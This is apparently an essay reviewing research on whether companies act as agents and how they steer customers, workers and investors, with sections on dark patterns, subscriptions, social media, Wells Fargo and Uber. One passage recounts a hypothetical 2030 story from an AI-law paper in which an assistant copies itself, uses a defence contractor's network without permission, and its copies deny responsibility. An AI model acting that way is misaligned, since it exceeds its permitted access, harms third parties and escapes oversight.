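Psychologists who study animals use a different test. Anthony Dickinson considered rats that had learned to press a lever for a reward. As Okasha describes it, if an experimenter then makes the reward unattractive, a rat that keeps pressing the lever is acting from habit, while a rat with a goal should stop. Dickinson also required that the animal learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, which Okasha thinks demands too much.

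Both ideas apply to companies. Suppose SF Fitness became so popular that it had a waiting list of people willing to pay more than its absent members. Keeping those members would now cost the company money. If it wanted profit, it should simplify the phone menu. If it were only following a routine, it would keep the menu as it was until someone noticed the problem. Or suppose a company's television advertisements stopped working and online ones started to. A planner would look for the change and move the budget. Selection would only shrink the company relative to rivals that had happened to advertise online.

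Another test is whether a company's conduct stays the same after its entire staff is replaced. If it does, the character of particular people cannot explain it. Legally, a company can remain the same company through such a change, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares companies to the ship of Theseus, which remains in service while its crew replaces every plank. Whether the conduct also persists is an empirical question. The Indian weaving plants dropped practices they had adopted partly because managers left, which was one of the main reasons, so at least some of those practices depended on particular people.

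Persistence alone is weak evidence of agency, because a river also keeps its course while all its water changes. It helps to look separately at a company's aims and methods as its staff are replaced. If new staff keep pursuing the old aim but change methods that stop working, the company looks like an agent. If they keep methods that no longer serve the aim, it looks like a bundle of routines. If the aim disappears when the old staff leave, the agents were probably the people. The replacement has to be gradual, because a company that lost everyone at once would also lose the unspoken knowledge its routines depend on.

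Behaviour alone may still be consistent with several goals, so Okasha thinks the best hope for an objective account of goals is to find an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. This is difficult in a tadpole, but companies write many of their goals down. One example is the internal document that gave the purpose of Amazon's Iliad process as retaining members who tried to cancel. A mission statement that no one consults does not count as such a representation, because it has no effect on what the company does. Investigators with access to budgets, bonus schemes and minutes can therefore test claims about a company's goals more directly than biologists can test claims about an animal's.

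### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues argue that selection could help turn a group of AI systems into a single legal agent. In their opening story, set in 2030, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. A court would struggle to say how many AI agents there were, let alone which one to hold liable.

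The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own it, AI systems would run it, and it would have legal personality like any other company. An AI manager would hold a digital key that authorised the A-corp's actions and could issue more limited permissions, such as one to spend up to $100. This would be a new kind of company, since Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

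Arbel and colleagues define an agent by its behaviour, as something that acts to bring about reasonably coherent goals, and do not claim that an A-corp would be conscious. They predict that it would become coherent because of what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI system needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. An AI manager would therefore give full control of the A-corp's assets only to systems that shared its goals. Even two copies of the same model might have different goals, if one were instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The first copy could still give the second a limited task, such as comparing taxi prices.

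Managers would sometimes trust the wrong system, which would spend the A-corp's assets on its own goals until the A-corp ran out of money and computing power. In the long run, the surviving A-corps would be those that happened to organise themselves around coherent goals. The law could then deter them from causing harm by threatening to take their property.

The argument about incentives is the stronger of the two. It assumes AI systems that already have goals and can plan, so selection only has to remove badly organised groups of agents, not create the agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues write that selection already removes badly organised companies today, but the evidence for this is weak, since unproductive companies often last a long time. Selection among A-corps might be faster, because they could copy software exactly and might fail within days of running out of money for computing.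 No A-corps exist yet, so nobody has measured this.

An A-corp could also be coherent without obeying the law. If breaking the law brings in 100 and carries a one in four chance of a 300 fine, the expected fine is 75, so a coherent agent that cares only about its resources will break the law. Limited liability makes this worse, because an A-corp with almost no assets has little to lose from a fine. Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and say the law could make owners more liable if that proved necessary.

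### Do companies seem evil because we treat them as people?

The Substack essay *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* accepts that companies pursue profit but blames much of the hostility towards them on a mistaken comparison with people. If Coca-Cola were a man, he would seem like a sociopath. He would have no friends, care about his business partners only while they were useful, and worry about his customers' hearts only if heart disease hurt sales. A lawnmower would also seem like a sociopath if it were a man. The essay recommends treating companies as optimisers and changing their incentives rather than appealing to their conscience.

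The essay is right that a lack of remorse means something different in a company than in a neighbour. But this does not make companies less like agents, and the lawnmower is a poor comparison because nobody can change how a lawnmower behaves by announcing a fine that starts next year. If a company changes its conduct in response to such a fine, we have predicted it correctly by assuming it has a goal and some information about the law, as the intentional stance recommends. Advising people to work through incentives also presupposes a fair amount of agency somewhere in the company.

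The essay also claims that free markets eliminate any growing company with "a shred of humanity in its heart". Evidence from manufacturing suggests that selection is much weaker than this, which may leave managers some room to act on conscience. The essay acknowledges that small companies mostly reflect their founders, and that some founders keep control as their companies grow. One reader asked whether the author would judge a company differently if its founders still held most of the votes. Critics of such a company could at least appeal to the consciences of the people who control it.

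## How companies steer customers

A company can steer its customers whether or not it counts as an agent. Much steering is harmless, such as when a shop moves its umbrellas to the door on wet days. Steering becomes exploitation only when it leaves people worse off by their own informed judgement. To measure exploitation, researchers need to know what the company changed and what its customers would have chosen if they had understood the offer and paid attention to it, but few studies establish both.

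### Why competition need not end exploitation

Competition can fail to stop companies from overcharging people who don't read the small print. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, showed that this can happen even when many companies compete and advertising is free. The economist Carl Shapiro had argued in 1995 that a rival could point out the overcharging, offer a fairer deal and take the business. He was writing about machines that need expensive supplies, and he expected manufacturers to win customers by advertising a lower total cost.

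A cheap printer with expensive ink illustrates their model. Suppose the printer costs 100 to make and a lifetime supply of ink costs almost nothing. The company can charge up to 60 for that ink before customers refuse to buy it. Buyers who know this in advance can avoid the ink by printing less and taking big jobs to a shop, though they would pay 15 to be spared the inconvenience. But four in five buyers are naive, meaning that they compare printers by price and think about ink only when they run out.

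Competition drives profits to zero. Ink brings in an average of 48 per printer sold (0.8 × 60), so the printer sells for 48 below cost, at 52. A naive buyer pays 52 for the printer and 60 for ink, a total of 112. An informed buyer pays 52 and puts up with inconvenience equivalent to 15, for a total of 67. The company makes 12 on each naive buyer and loses 48 on each informed one. With four naive buyers for every informed one, the gains and losses balance.

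Suppose an honest rival offers the same printer for 100 with free ink, and advertises to explain the trick. Anyone who sees the advertisement learns how to get the first company's printer for 67, counting the nuisance, so nobody pays the rival 100. The rival has only taught people how to take advantage of its competitor, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

The trick works only if enough buyers are naive. A company that hides its ink price earns 60 from each naive buyer and nothing from the rest. A company that advertises its ink price can charge everyone up to 15, because below that price avoiding the ink is not worth the trouble. Hiding therefore brings in more money per printer when

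share of naive buyers × 60 > 15

or when more than a quarter of buyers are naive. In general, the naive share has to exceed the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by its price. If only a tenth of buyers were naive, hiding would bring in 6 per printer and openness 15, so an open company could sell its printers more cheaply and Shapiro would be right.

The trick is harder to sustain when customers learn. If naive buyers stop paying full price after buying half of their cartridges, the share of buyers who must be naive for the trick to work doubles to half. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies think of new charges.

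In Gabaix and Laibson's model, naive buyers lose 12 compared with the honest price of 100, while informed buyers save 33. The industry's profits are the same whether companies hide the price of ink or reveal it, because competition makes them return the ink money to customers through cheaper printers. So a company may have to exploit its customers to keep up with its rivals, even though doing so doesn't make it richer.

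Some real markets looked like this in the early 2000s. In surveys quoted by Gabaix and Laibson, only 3 per cent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although its cartridges would cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. On Hewlett-Packard's website, that cost took more clicks to reach than any other information about the printer. In another survey, about half of British bank customers had no idea what their bank charged for common services. These figures show that many buyers were uninformed, but not that hiding costs was the more profitable policy. Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argue that some companies are short-sighted and would earn more from a reputation for low add-on prices.

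George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made the much wider claim in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if people have a weakness someone could profit from, some seller will exploit it. They compared sellers looking for such opportunities to shoppers at a supermarket checkout, who join any queue that looks shorter until all the queues are about equal. Their claim covers temptation and false beliefs as well as hidden prices, and they supported it mainly with examples, from cinnamon rolls to mortgages.

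Akerlof and Shiller were probably right that somebody usually tries to exploit customers. But unlike Gabaix and Laibson, they didn't give a condition under which the attempt fails. Sellers also try to profit by protecting people. For example, several companies now sell subscriptions to a service that finds and cancels customers' forgotten subscriptions. How much exploitation remains has to be measured separately in each market.

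### Gym memberships

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per expected visit, though the same clubs sold a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they could have saved $600 over their membership.

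People on monthly contracts were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a full year, even though the monthly contract cost more and its main advantage was the freedom to leave. This makes sense because the monthly contract renewed automatically, while the annual one expired. Members who cancelled had typically stopped going more than two months earlier.

Overconfidence explains the pattern better than a deliberate choice to pay $17 a visit. In a small, separate survey by DellaVigna and Malmendier, gym-goers expected to go about twice as often as members actually did. Some people might still choose a flat fee knowingly, because it makes each extra visit free and could help them exercise more.

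It is less clear that the clubs steered anyone. They offered the cheaper pass openly and did not create the members' optimism, but they did control which contract renewed automatically.

### Subscriptions people forget to cancel

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured what automatic renewal is worth to sellers. They used records from a large American payment card network, covering 635,021 subscriptions to ten big services in areas such as entertainment, security and newspapers. Their agreement with the network barred them from naming the services, which they label A to J.

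The researchers compared ordinary months with months in which a customer's card expired or was lost or stolen. Someone who does nothing normally stays subscribed, but after a card is replaced they eventually lose the subscription, because the seller needs the new card's details. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 8 percentage points a month around a replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. If every subscriber had wanted the service and paid attention, replacing a card would have made little difference.

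Customers seem to have let their subscriptions lapse rather than moved them to a different card. Einav and colleagues checked this by looking at other spending on the replacement cards. Spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level within a couple of months, which suggests that customers otherwise used the new card as they had used the old one.

To estimate the drop in money terms, they assumed that each subscriber has some probability of noticing the subscription in a given month, and then cancels if it is no longer worth the price. The fitted probability averaged 0.18. At that rate, a subscriber decides whether to keep the subscription about once every five and a half months. For service I, the probability was under 0.05, or less than once in twenty months.

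Inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average, so it would account for nearly half of a typical service's revenue. The effect varied widely between services. Revenue rose by 14 per cent at service G, where the average subscription lasted 23.8 months instead of 20.4, and by 230 per cent at service B, where it lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9. If both services charged $15 a month, inattention would cost the average subscriber about $50 at G and about $155 at B.

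The data fit nearly as well with another explanation, that people know they are paying but find both cancelling and entering new card details a chore. On that assumption, the average increase in revenue was 120 per cent. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but they can't use their data to distinguish between the two explanations.

Both figures hold prices and the number of sign-ups fixed, so they probably overstate what companies gain overall. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the offer renewed automatically than when it ended by itself. Some customers evidently avoid offers that renew automatically because they know they tend to forget to cancel.

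The harm to customers is harder to judge. In *Discussion*, a response to the study, Strulov-Shlain concluded that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, and called this bad but "unclear just how bad". Automatic renewal also spares people who want a service from signing up again every month. The study did not examine what the ten companies did to encourage forgetting. Amazon's records on Prime are valuable partly because they show managers choosing how hard to make cancelling.

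### Experiments on manipulative web pages

Researchers can test dark patterns by building the pages themselves. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a large sample of American adults a fictitious identity-theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody was charged and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

Some participants saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, where the page recommended accepting and made people go through further screens to decline. A third group saw an aggressive version with more obstacles, such as information screens they could not skip at once. About 11 per cent accepted the plain offer, 26 per cent the mild version and 42 per cent the aggressive one. So more than half of those who accepted under the mild design, and nearly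 three-quarters under the aggressive one, would have declined a plain offer.

Quoting a much higher monthly price made little difference to how many people accepted the plan, which would be odd if they were weighing it up. The aggressive version also made participants angry, while the mild one did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers may do best with mild manipulation. People with less education were especially susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns one at a time. Hiding information, asking trick questions and creating obstacles worked best, while several other common techniques were much less effective.

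University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a newer experiment on such designs, in which Strahilevitz and others built a realistic imitation of a streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up. Each participant made six choices about privacy. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some pages nagged people who had refused to share data, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. These designs led people to give up more data, even in the group told to protect it. Because the researchers knew what that group was trying to do, the experiment is unusually good evidence that manipulation can keep people from doing what they intend.

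In real browsing, the effects depend heavily on the design. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) persuaded people to install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw. Without manipulation, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, while changes to colour and prominence had smaller effects. The high starting rate limits how many people a manipulative notice can sway.

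Some experiments are weaker evidence than others. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that every dark pattern tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, but the purchases were hypothetical, and people may buy more freely when they won't have to pay. Even Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants dealt with an unfamiliar seller only once, during a survey, and could not ask for a refund or warn their friends.

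### Social media use that people would rather avoid

Social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend more time on their services. They constantly test designs, often judging them by how much people use the service. Users may not want to spend that time, and economists have found several ways to ask them.

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their use. They gave some participants a tool for limiting their own future time on each app. Nobody paid this group to use less, and they could set any limit or none. Over twelve weeks, participants with the tool spent 22 minutes a day less than those without it on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a reduction of 16 per cent.

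Allcott and colleagues paid another group to cut back for three weeks. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the same apps about 19 minutes a day less than people who had never been paid, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. The researchers estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

The 16 per cent is a direct measurement, while the 31 per cent depends on a model of habits and temptation. Both count as unwanted use because participants chose their own limits. But neither shows how much of that use results from the companies' designs. People also watch more television than they plan to, and a service full of their friends would be tempting even if it weren't designed to be.

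A different problem arises when people use a service only because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real payments depended on the answers, so students had a reason to be honest. If others stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But if the other students at their university left too, they were willing to pay an average of $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram.

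In this experiment, most of the apparent value students got from TikTok came from not being left out, and the average user would have preferred that nobody on campus had it. A student might therefore refuse $50 to give up TikTok mainly because other students would still be using it. A company in this position can keep its users without tricking them. Once enough people have joined, it is reasonable for each person to stay, even though the group is worse off. The study covered only students over a single month, though, and older people who use Instagram to follow distant relatives may feel differently.

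### What feeds show people

Companies also decide what users see. Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to click, reply or share. In early 2023, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking matches what people want in a study of about 800 Twitter users. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking for each user with the most recent posts from accounts the user followed, and asked each user about both sets.

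In Twitter's ranked feed, 62 per cent of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. The share expressing hostility to the other political side was also higher, at 46 per cent compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the political ones. Engagement therefore matched users' preferences in some areas but not in others, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

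Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by users' stated preferences. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it also tended to show users more posts from their own political side. The differences between the feeds were moderate, since about half of the political posts expressed anger even with no ranking.

Larger experiments have found that feeds change behaviour much more than opinions. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give tens of thousands of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on both services, so the usual ranking is good at holding attention. But their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably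 change. Three months may be too short to undo years of exposure, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds.

Effects on mood are also small. In an experiment with more than 35,000 people before the same election, Allcott and another group of colleagues paid some of them to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The larger improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A small average effect could still hide serious harm to a few people, and these experiments studied adults.

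### The social media trials of 2026

Most of the recent American lawsuits concern children and teenagers. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their services as a child, a day after campaigners celebrated another verdict in New Mexico. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury determined Meta had designed its platforms "to hook young users without concern for their well-being".

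The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July.

In August, Meta settled claims by 47 states and ended another trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

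A second Los Angeles test case never reached a verdict. Two teenagers blamed the design of social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Meta settled with both in October (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*). Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

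The verdict is evidence about whether a company's design choices seriously harmed a particular child, which the experiments do not address. But a jury that hears one person's history cannot determine how many others were harmed, or how much less they would have used a differently designed service. Settlements reveal even less, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because it fears the cost of thousands of further cases. The $17 billion shows that Meta took the legal risk seriously, but it is not an estimate of the harm.

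### What customers gain

Studies of exploitation focus on harmful cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary purchases. Most of the time, people who buy bread, shoes or a bus ticket want what they are buying, know roughly what it is worth to them, and will buy it again only if they are satisfied.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how innovators and consumers shared the benefits of new technology from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value as extra profit. Nearly all of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied each innovation and prices fell. The innovators' share should be far higher if companies were good at capturing the value of their products.

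Nordhaus's estimate covers the whole economy over half a century. He inferred the benefits of innovation from productivity and profits and did not assess whether purchases were wise, so a cheaper way of making cigarettes would count as a gain. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that companies keep little of the value innovation creates, but weak evidence about how often they mislead people.

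Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) measured the benefit to buyers more directly in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*. They used small jumps in Uber's prices at busy times to estimate how many riders would still take a trip if it cost more. For every dollar riders spent on Uber's basic service in 2015, they gained about $1.60 of value beyond what they paid. One of the researchers worked for Uber, but the method relies on how riders responded to price changes rather than on what they said.

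Many online services are free. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much money they would need to go without various services for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines and $322 for social media. The findings on TikTok and Instagram suggest that the social media figure overstates the benefit, since it includes compensation for being left out. This problem hardly affects the search engine figure, because people don't need a search engine just because their friends have one.

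Companies are also worse at persuasion than their budgets suggest. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 brands of everyday goods such as food and household products. They estimated that doubling a typical brand's television advertising would raise its sales by only about 1 per cent, and for many brands they could not distinguish the effect from zero. For more than 80 per cent of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. This suggests that some managers have spent years paying for advertising that barely changes what customers buy.

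### How large the effects are

Companies steer people most successfully when they control what happens if a customer does nothing. Automatic renewal can double a service's revenue from the people who sign up, and the most effective dark patterns similarly make refusing slower or harder than agreeing. Television advertising has to change what people want to buy, sometimes days before they reach a shop, and usually has very little effect. Social media's influence falls between these extremes. People who can easily limit their own use cut it by about a sixth, a modest part of each person's day that adds up to a great deal of time across billions of users.

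It is less certain how much of this steering is exploitation than how much it changes behaviour. The evidence of exploitation is strongest for unwanted subscriptions and for people who share data after setting out to protect it, because researchers can compare what people did with what they wanted. It is weaker for social media, where people have mixed wishes and are partly attracted by other people. Hidden fees clearly catch many buyers out, but competition may return much of the money through lower prices, so the fees alone overstate the loss.

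In several important markets, there is little evidence on whether companies steer customers. Food companies refine their recipes through taste tests, and in an American experiment, adults living in a research hospital ate about 500 calories more a day when their meals were ultra-processed. But the experiment had only 20 participants and lasted four weeks, and it tested the food, not whether manufacturers had designed it to make people overeat. In gambling and mobile games, the companies hold most of the useful data. Children, the age group at the centre of the lawsuits, are among the hardest to study because long-term experiments on them would raise ethical problems.

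The largest gap in the evidence is the companies' own records. Outside researchers can build imitation websites or study what customers do when their bank cards expire, but a large online company may run more experiments on its customers in a month than academics have published on dark patterns. Even those experiments cannot show how much of the extra revenue came from exploiting customers, unless the company also asked them whether they were glad they bought the product.

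## How companies steer employees and investors

Companies also steer their employees and investors, though in these cases it is often unclear who is doing the steering. A sales target might serve the company, the manager who set it or the shareholders, and what suits one can harm the others. Some economists think the company itself never steers anyone, because it is only an arrangement among people.

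### The company as a set of contracts

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, took this contract view so far that they saw little sense in distinguishing people inside the company from those outside it, since workers and suppliers both simply have contracts with it. They also thought it "seriously misleading" to ask whether a company has a social responsibility. On this view, a company's apparent will is the conduct of particular people with private interests.

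Those interests can conflict, which gives rise to the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who hires, and the agent is the person hired to make decisions for them. ("Agent" here has its legal meaning, a representative, rather than a system with goals.)

Shareholders own a company but don't always control it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means called this the separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American non-financial companies, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge the managers.

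The problem gets worse as a manager's own stake shrinks. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $10 million. A company jet costs $1 million, but she would get only $300,000 worth of enjoyment from it, so she doesn't buy it. If she sells 80 per cent of her shares, the jet will cost her only a fifth of its price, or $200,000, and she will buy it. Investors who foresee this will pay $7.2 million for their 80 per cent instead of $8 million. The founder therefore bears the whole loss of $700,000. She would pay for an audit, or sign a contract that forbids buying the jet, if that cost her less.

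Jensen and Meckling called the total of such losses agency costs. These costs include the principal's spending on supervision, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the principal's remaining losses from the agent's decisions.

The contract view also relies on market selection. Fama and Jensen argued that the organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They used this to explain why certain kinds of contract are common. If selection among companies is as weak as the evidence from manufacturing suggests, many companies could keep badly designed contracts for a long time.

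### What each account predicts

If Jensen and Meckling are right, identifiable people should gain from any harmful practice at a company, and the practice should end when they stop benefiting. If the company is an agent in its own right, the practice should serve the company and continue even when its managers change. A practice that benefits neither those people nor the company would fit neither account well, and would look more like a routine that people follow out of habit or a case of Goodhart's law.

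Even such a practice would not refute the contract view, because people who each act in their own interest can all end up worse off. An employee might cheat to keep her job, and her manager might ignore the cheating to keep his. Both do better than they would as the only honest person in the branch, although everyone might prefer an honest company. So we also need to know who could have changed the practice and what happened when people tried.

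### Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted that between 2002 and 2016 its employees forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' permission and hid this by changing customers' contact details. Top managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, had known about such practices since 2002.

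The employees were trying to meet sales targets. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors oversaw, describes how the targets worked. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Regular reports ranked regions and districts against each other. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

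Each year's target was based on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers never used, so staff had to open even more unwanted accounts to show growth. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012.

The bank had tried to prevent this by giving staff credit only for accounts that contained money. Some bankers evaded the rule by temporarily moving a customer's money into the new account, which the bank called "simulated funding". Others replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that the bank's satisfaction survey could not reach anyone who might complain.

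The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) lists 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card accounts at Wells Fargo that customers may not have authorised, from a period of just over four years. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the method behind such estimates. The accounts brought in only about $2.4 million in fees, a little over a dollar each. Managers knew that low-quality accounts cost the bank money, but they tolerated them because they feared that stricter rules would also reduce good sales.

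So the bank gained very little directly. The clearest gains went to managers with high sales, who were promoted, and to senior executives, who earned many millions. Junior employees gained much less. Those who had cheated usually told investigators that they did it because of pressure to meet targets, and seldom mentioned bonuses.

#### Whether the conduct outlasted the staff

The conduct continued even as the employees involved changed. At least 30 per cent of the division's employees left in every twelve-month period between 2011 and 2015, and 41 per cent left in one of those periods. The bank's internal investigators expected 680 cases of sales cheating in 2004, up from 63 in 2000, and allegations kept rising until the end of 2013.

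New employees learned the methods from colleagues, and people who changed branches took the methods with them. One manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that debit cards "came with" their accounts. Arizona rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years under a manager who made several calls a day about sales. The bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. The practice clearly spread by heredity within the company, even though it lost money.

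The senior managers, by contrast, mostly stayed. Carrie Tolstedt ran regional banking from 2002 and the whole division from 2007 until July 2016. When regional leaders told her team that the targets encouraged cheating, the team assumed they just wanted easier targets. The bank abolished the targets in September 2016, weeks after she left and days after it settled with regulators. The cheating therefore seems to have depended on the targets and the few people who defended them, and not on which employees did it.

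Individual managers lower in the company also made a difference. After an aggressive regional president moved from Los Angeles to Florida in 2009, account quality improved in Los Angeles, and by 2012 it was worse in Florida than in the division as a whole. But Los Angeles became a centre of simulated funding under her successor.

#### Who paid

Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank fired about 5,300 employees for breaking sales rules, nearly all of them junior. Executives were reassured that this was only about 1 per cent of the division's staff each year, but the figure left out anyone the bank had not caught. The board first learned the total from the settlements in September 2016.

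The board then dismissed five senior executives and cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay. Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and her sentence included six months of home confinement. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the OCC, the federal bank regulator, collected more than $43 million in penalties, including $17.5 million from former chief executive John Stumpf. The OCC ended the last case in October 2025 by dropping a $10 million penalty against Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's former chief risk officer. She maintains that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks, and that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one per branch per year.

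The bank paid $3 billion in the 2020 settlement, about 70 times what the OCC collected from executives. Its shareholders bore that cost, though its managers had misled them too.

The directors had an interest in blaming Tolstedt's division rather than themselves, and *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called their report only nominally independent. But the facts the bank admitted to prosecutors also put most of the responsibility on the division's leaders. Those leaders steered the employees, who then harmed the customers. The contract view explains who gained better than it explains how the methods passed from one set of employees to the next. The company as a whole looks like a poorly connected agent, because its board had the power to stop the conduct but did not know its extent.

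### How managers adapt to get promoted

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed more than a hundred managers at a few large American companies. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), he reported that they believed promotion beyond a certain level depended less on good work than on loyalty to the right people. A former vice president told him that what is right in a company is "what the guy above you wants from you".

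Managers in Jackall's account could also escape the consequences of their mistakes by moving up quickly. A plant manager might put off maintenance to raise this year's profit, get promoted for it, and leave a successor to deal with the broken machines. This is a textbook principal-agent problem, because the manager benefits by harming the company.

But Jackall also described how many managers came to see right and wrong as a matter of what the situation and their superiors required, rather than simply hiding their own moral views at work. That change is harder to express in contracts. Managers who could not adapt tended to stop rising, so promotion selected for those who could. Jensen and Meckling's theory starts with individuals who already have their own aims. If a career inside a company changes those aims, the company's hierarchy partly explains what its managers want.

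Drawing on Jackall's book, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued more broadly in his essay series *Immoral Mazes* (2019–20) that organisations with many layers of management tend to become like this. In his view, middle managers mostly judge one another and can rarely point to results of their own, so they compete by giving up everything else for success, including their scruples. He advised readers to avoid such jobs.

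The mechanism is plausible, but Jackall studied only a few companies that let him in, and neither he nor Mowshowitz measured how common such behaviour is. Wells Fargo partly supports the claim. Its branches promoted people for sales figures, and even senior leaders were often afraid to disagree with Tolstedt. But several regional leaders objected to the targets for years, and the board later credited them for it. In these accounts, it is mostly managers who steer other managers, often at the owners' expense.

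### How apps steer drivers

Ride-hailing companies steer drivers mainly through software. Uber used to pay its British drivers a fixed share of each fare, most recently 75 per cent. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their records. Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. When time spent waiting for a trip is excluded, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the decline therefore came from longer waits, which Uber does not pay for.

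Uber's average cut remained 25 per cent, as the company has said, but its cut of individual fares varied widely. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Drivers told them that many newcomers had joined, which would have lengthened waits anyway. The volunteers may also have had more complaints about Uber than most drivers.

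Kala (2025) tried to isolate the effect by comparing drivers who moved to algorithmic pay at different times. Algorithmic pay reduced earnings per trip, especially for drivers who rarely refused trips. Kala attributes this to the algorithm using each driver's past decisions to estimate the lowest pay they will accept. If one driver will accept £8 for a trip and another insists on £12, a company that knows this can pay the first driver £4 less. But Kala also found shorter waits and lower fares, the opposite of what happened in Britain.

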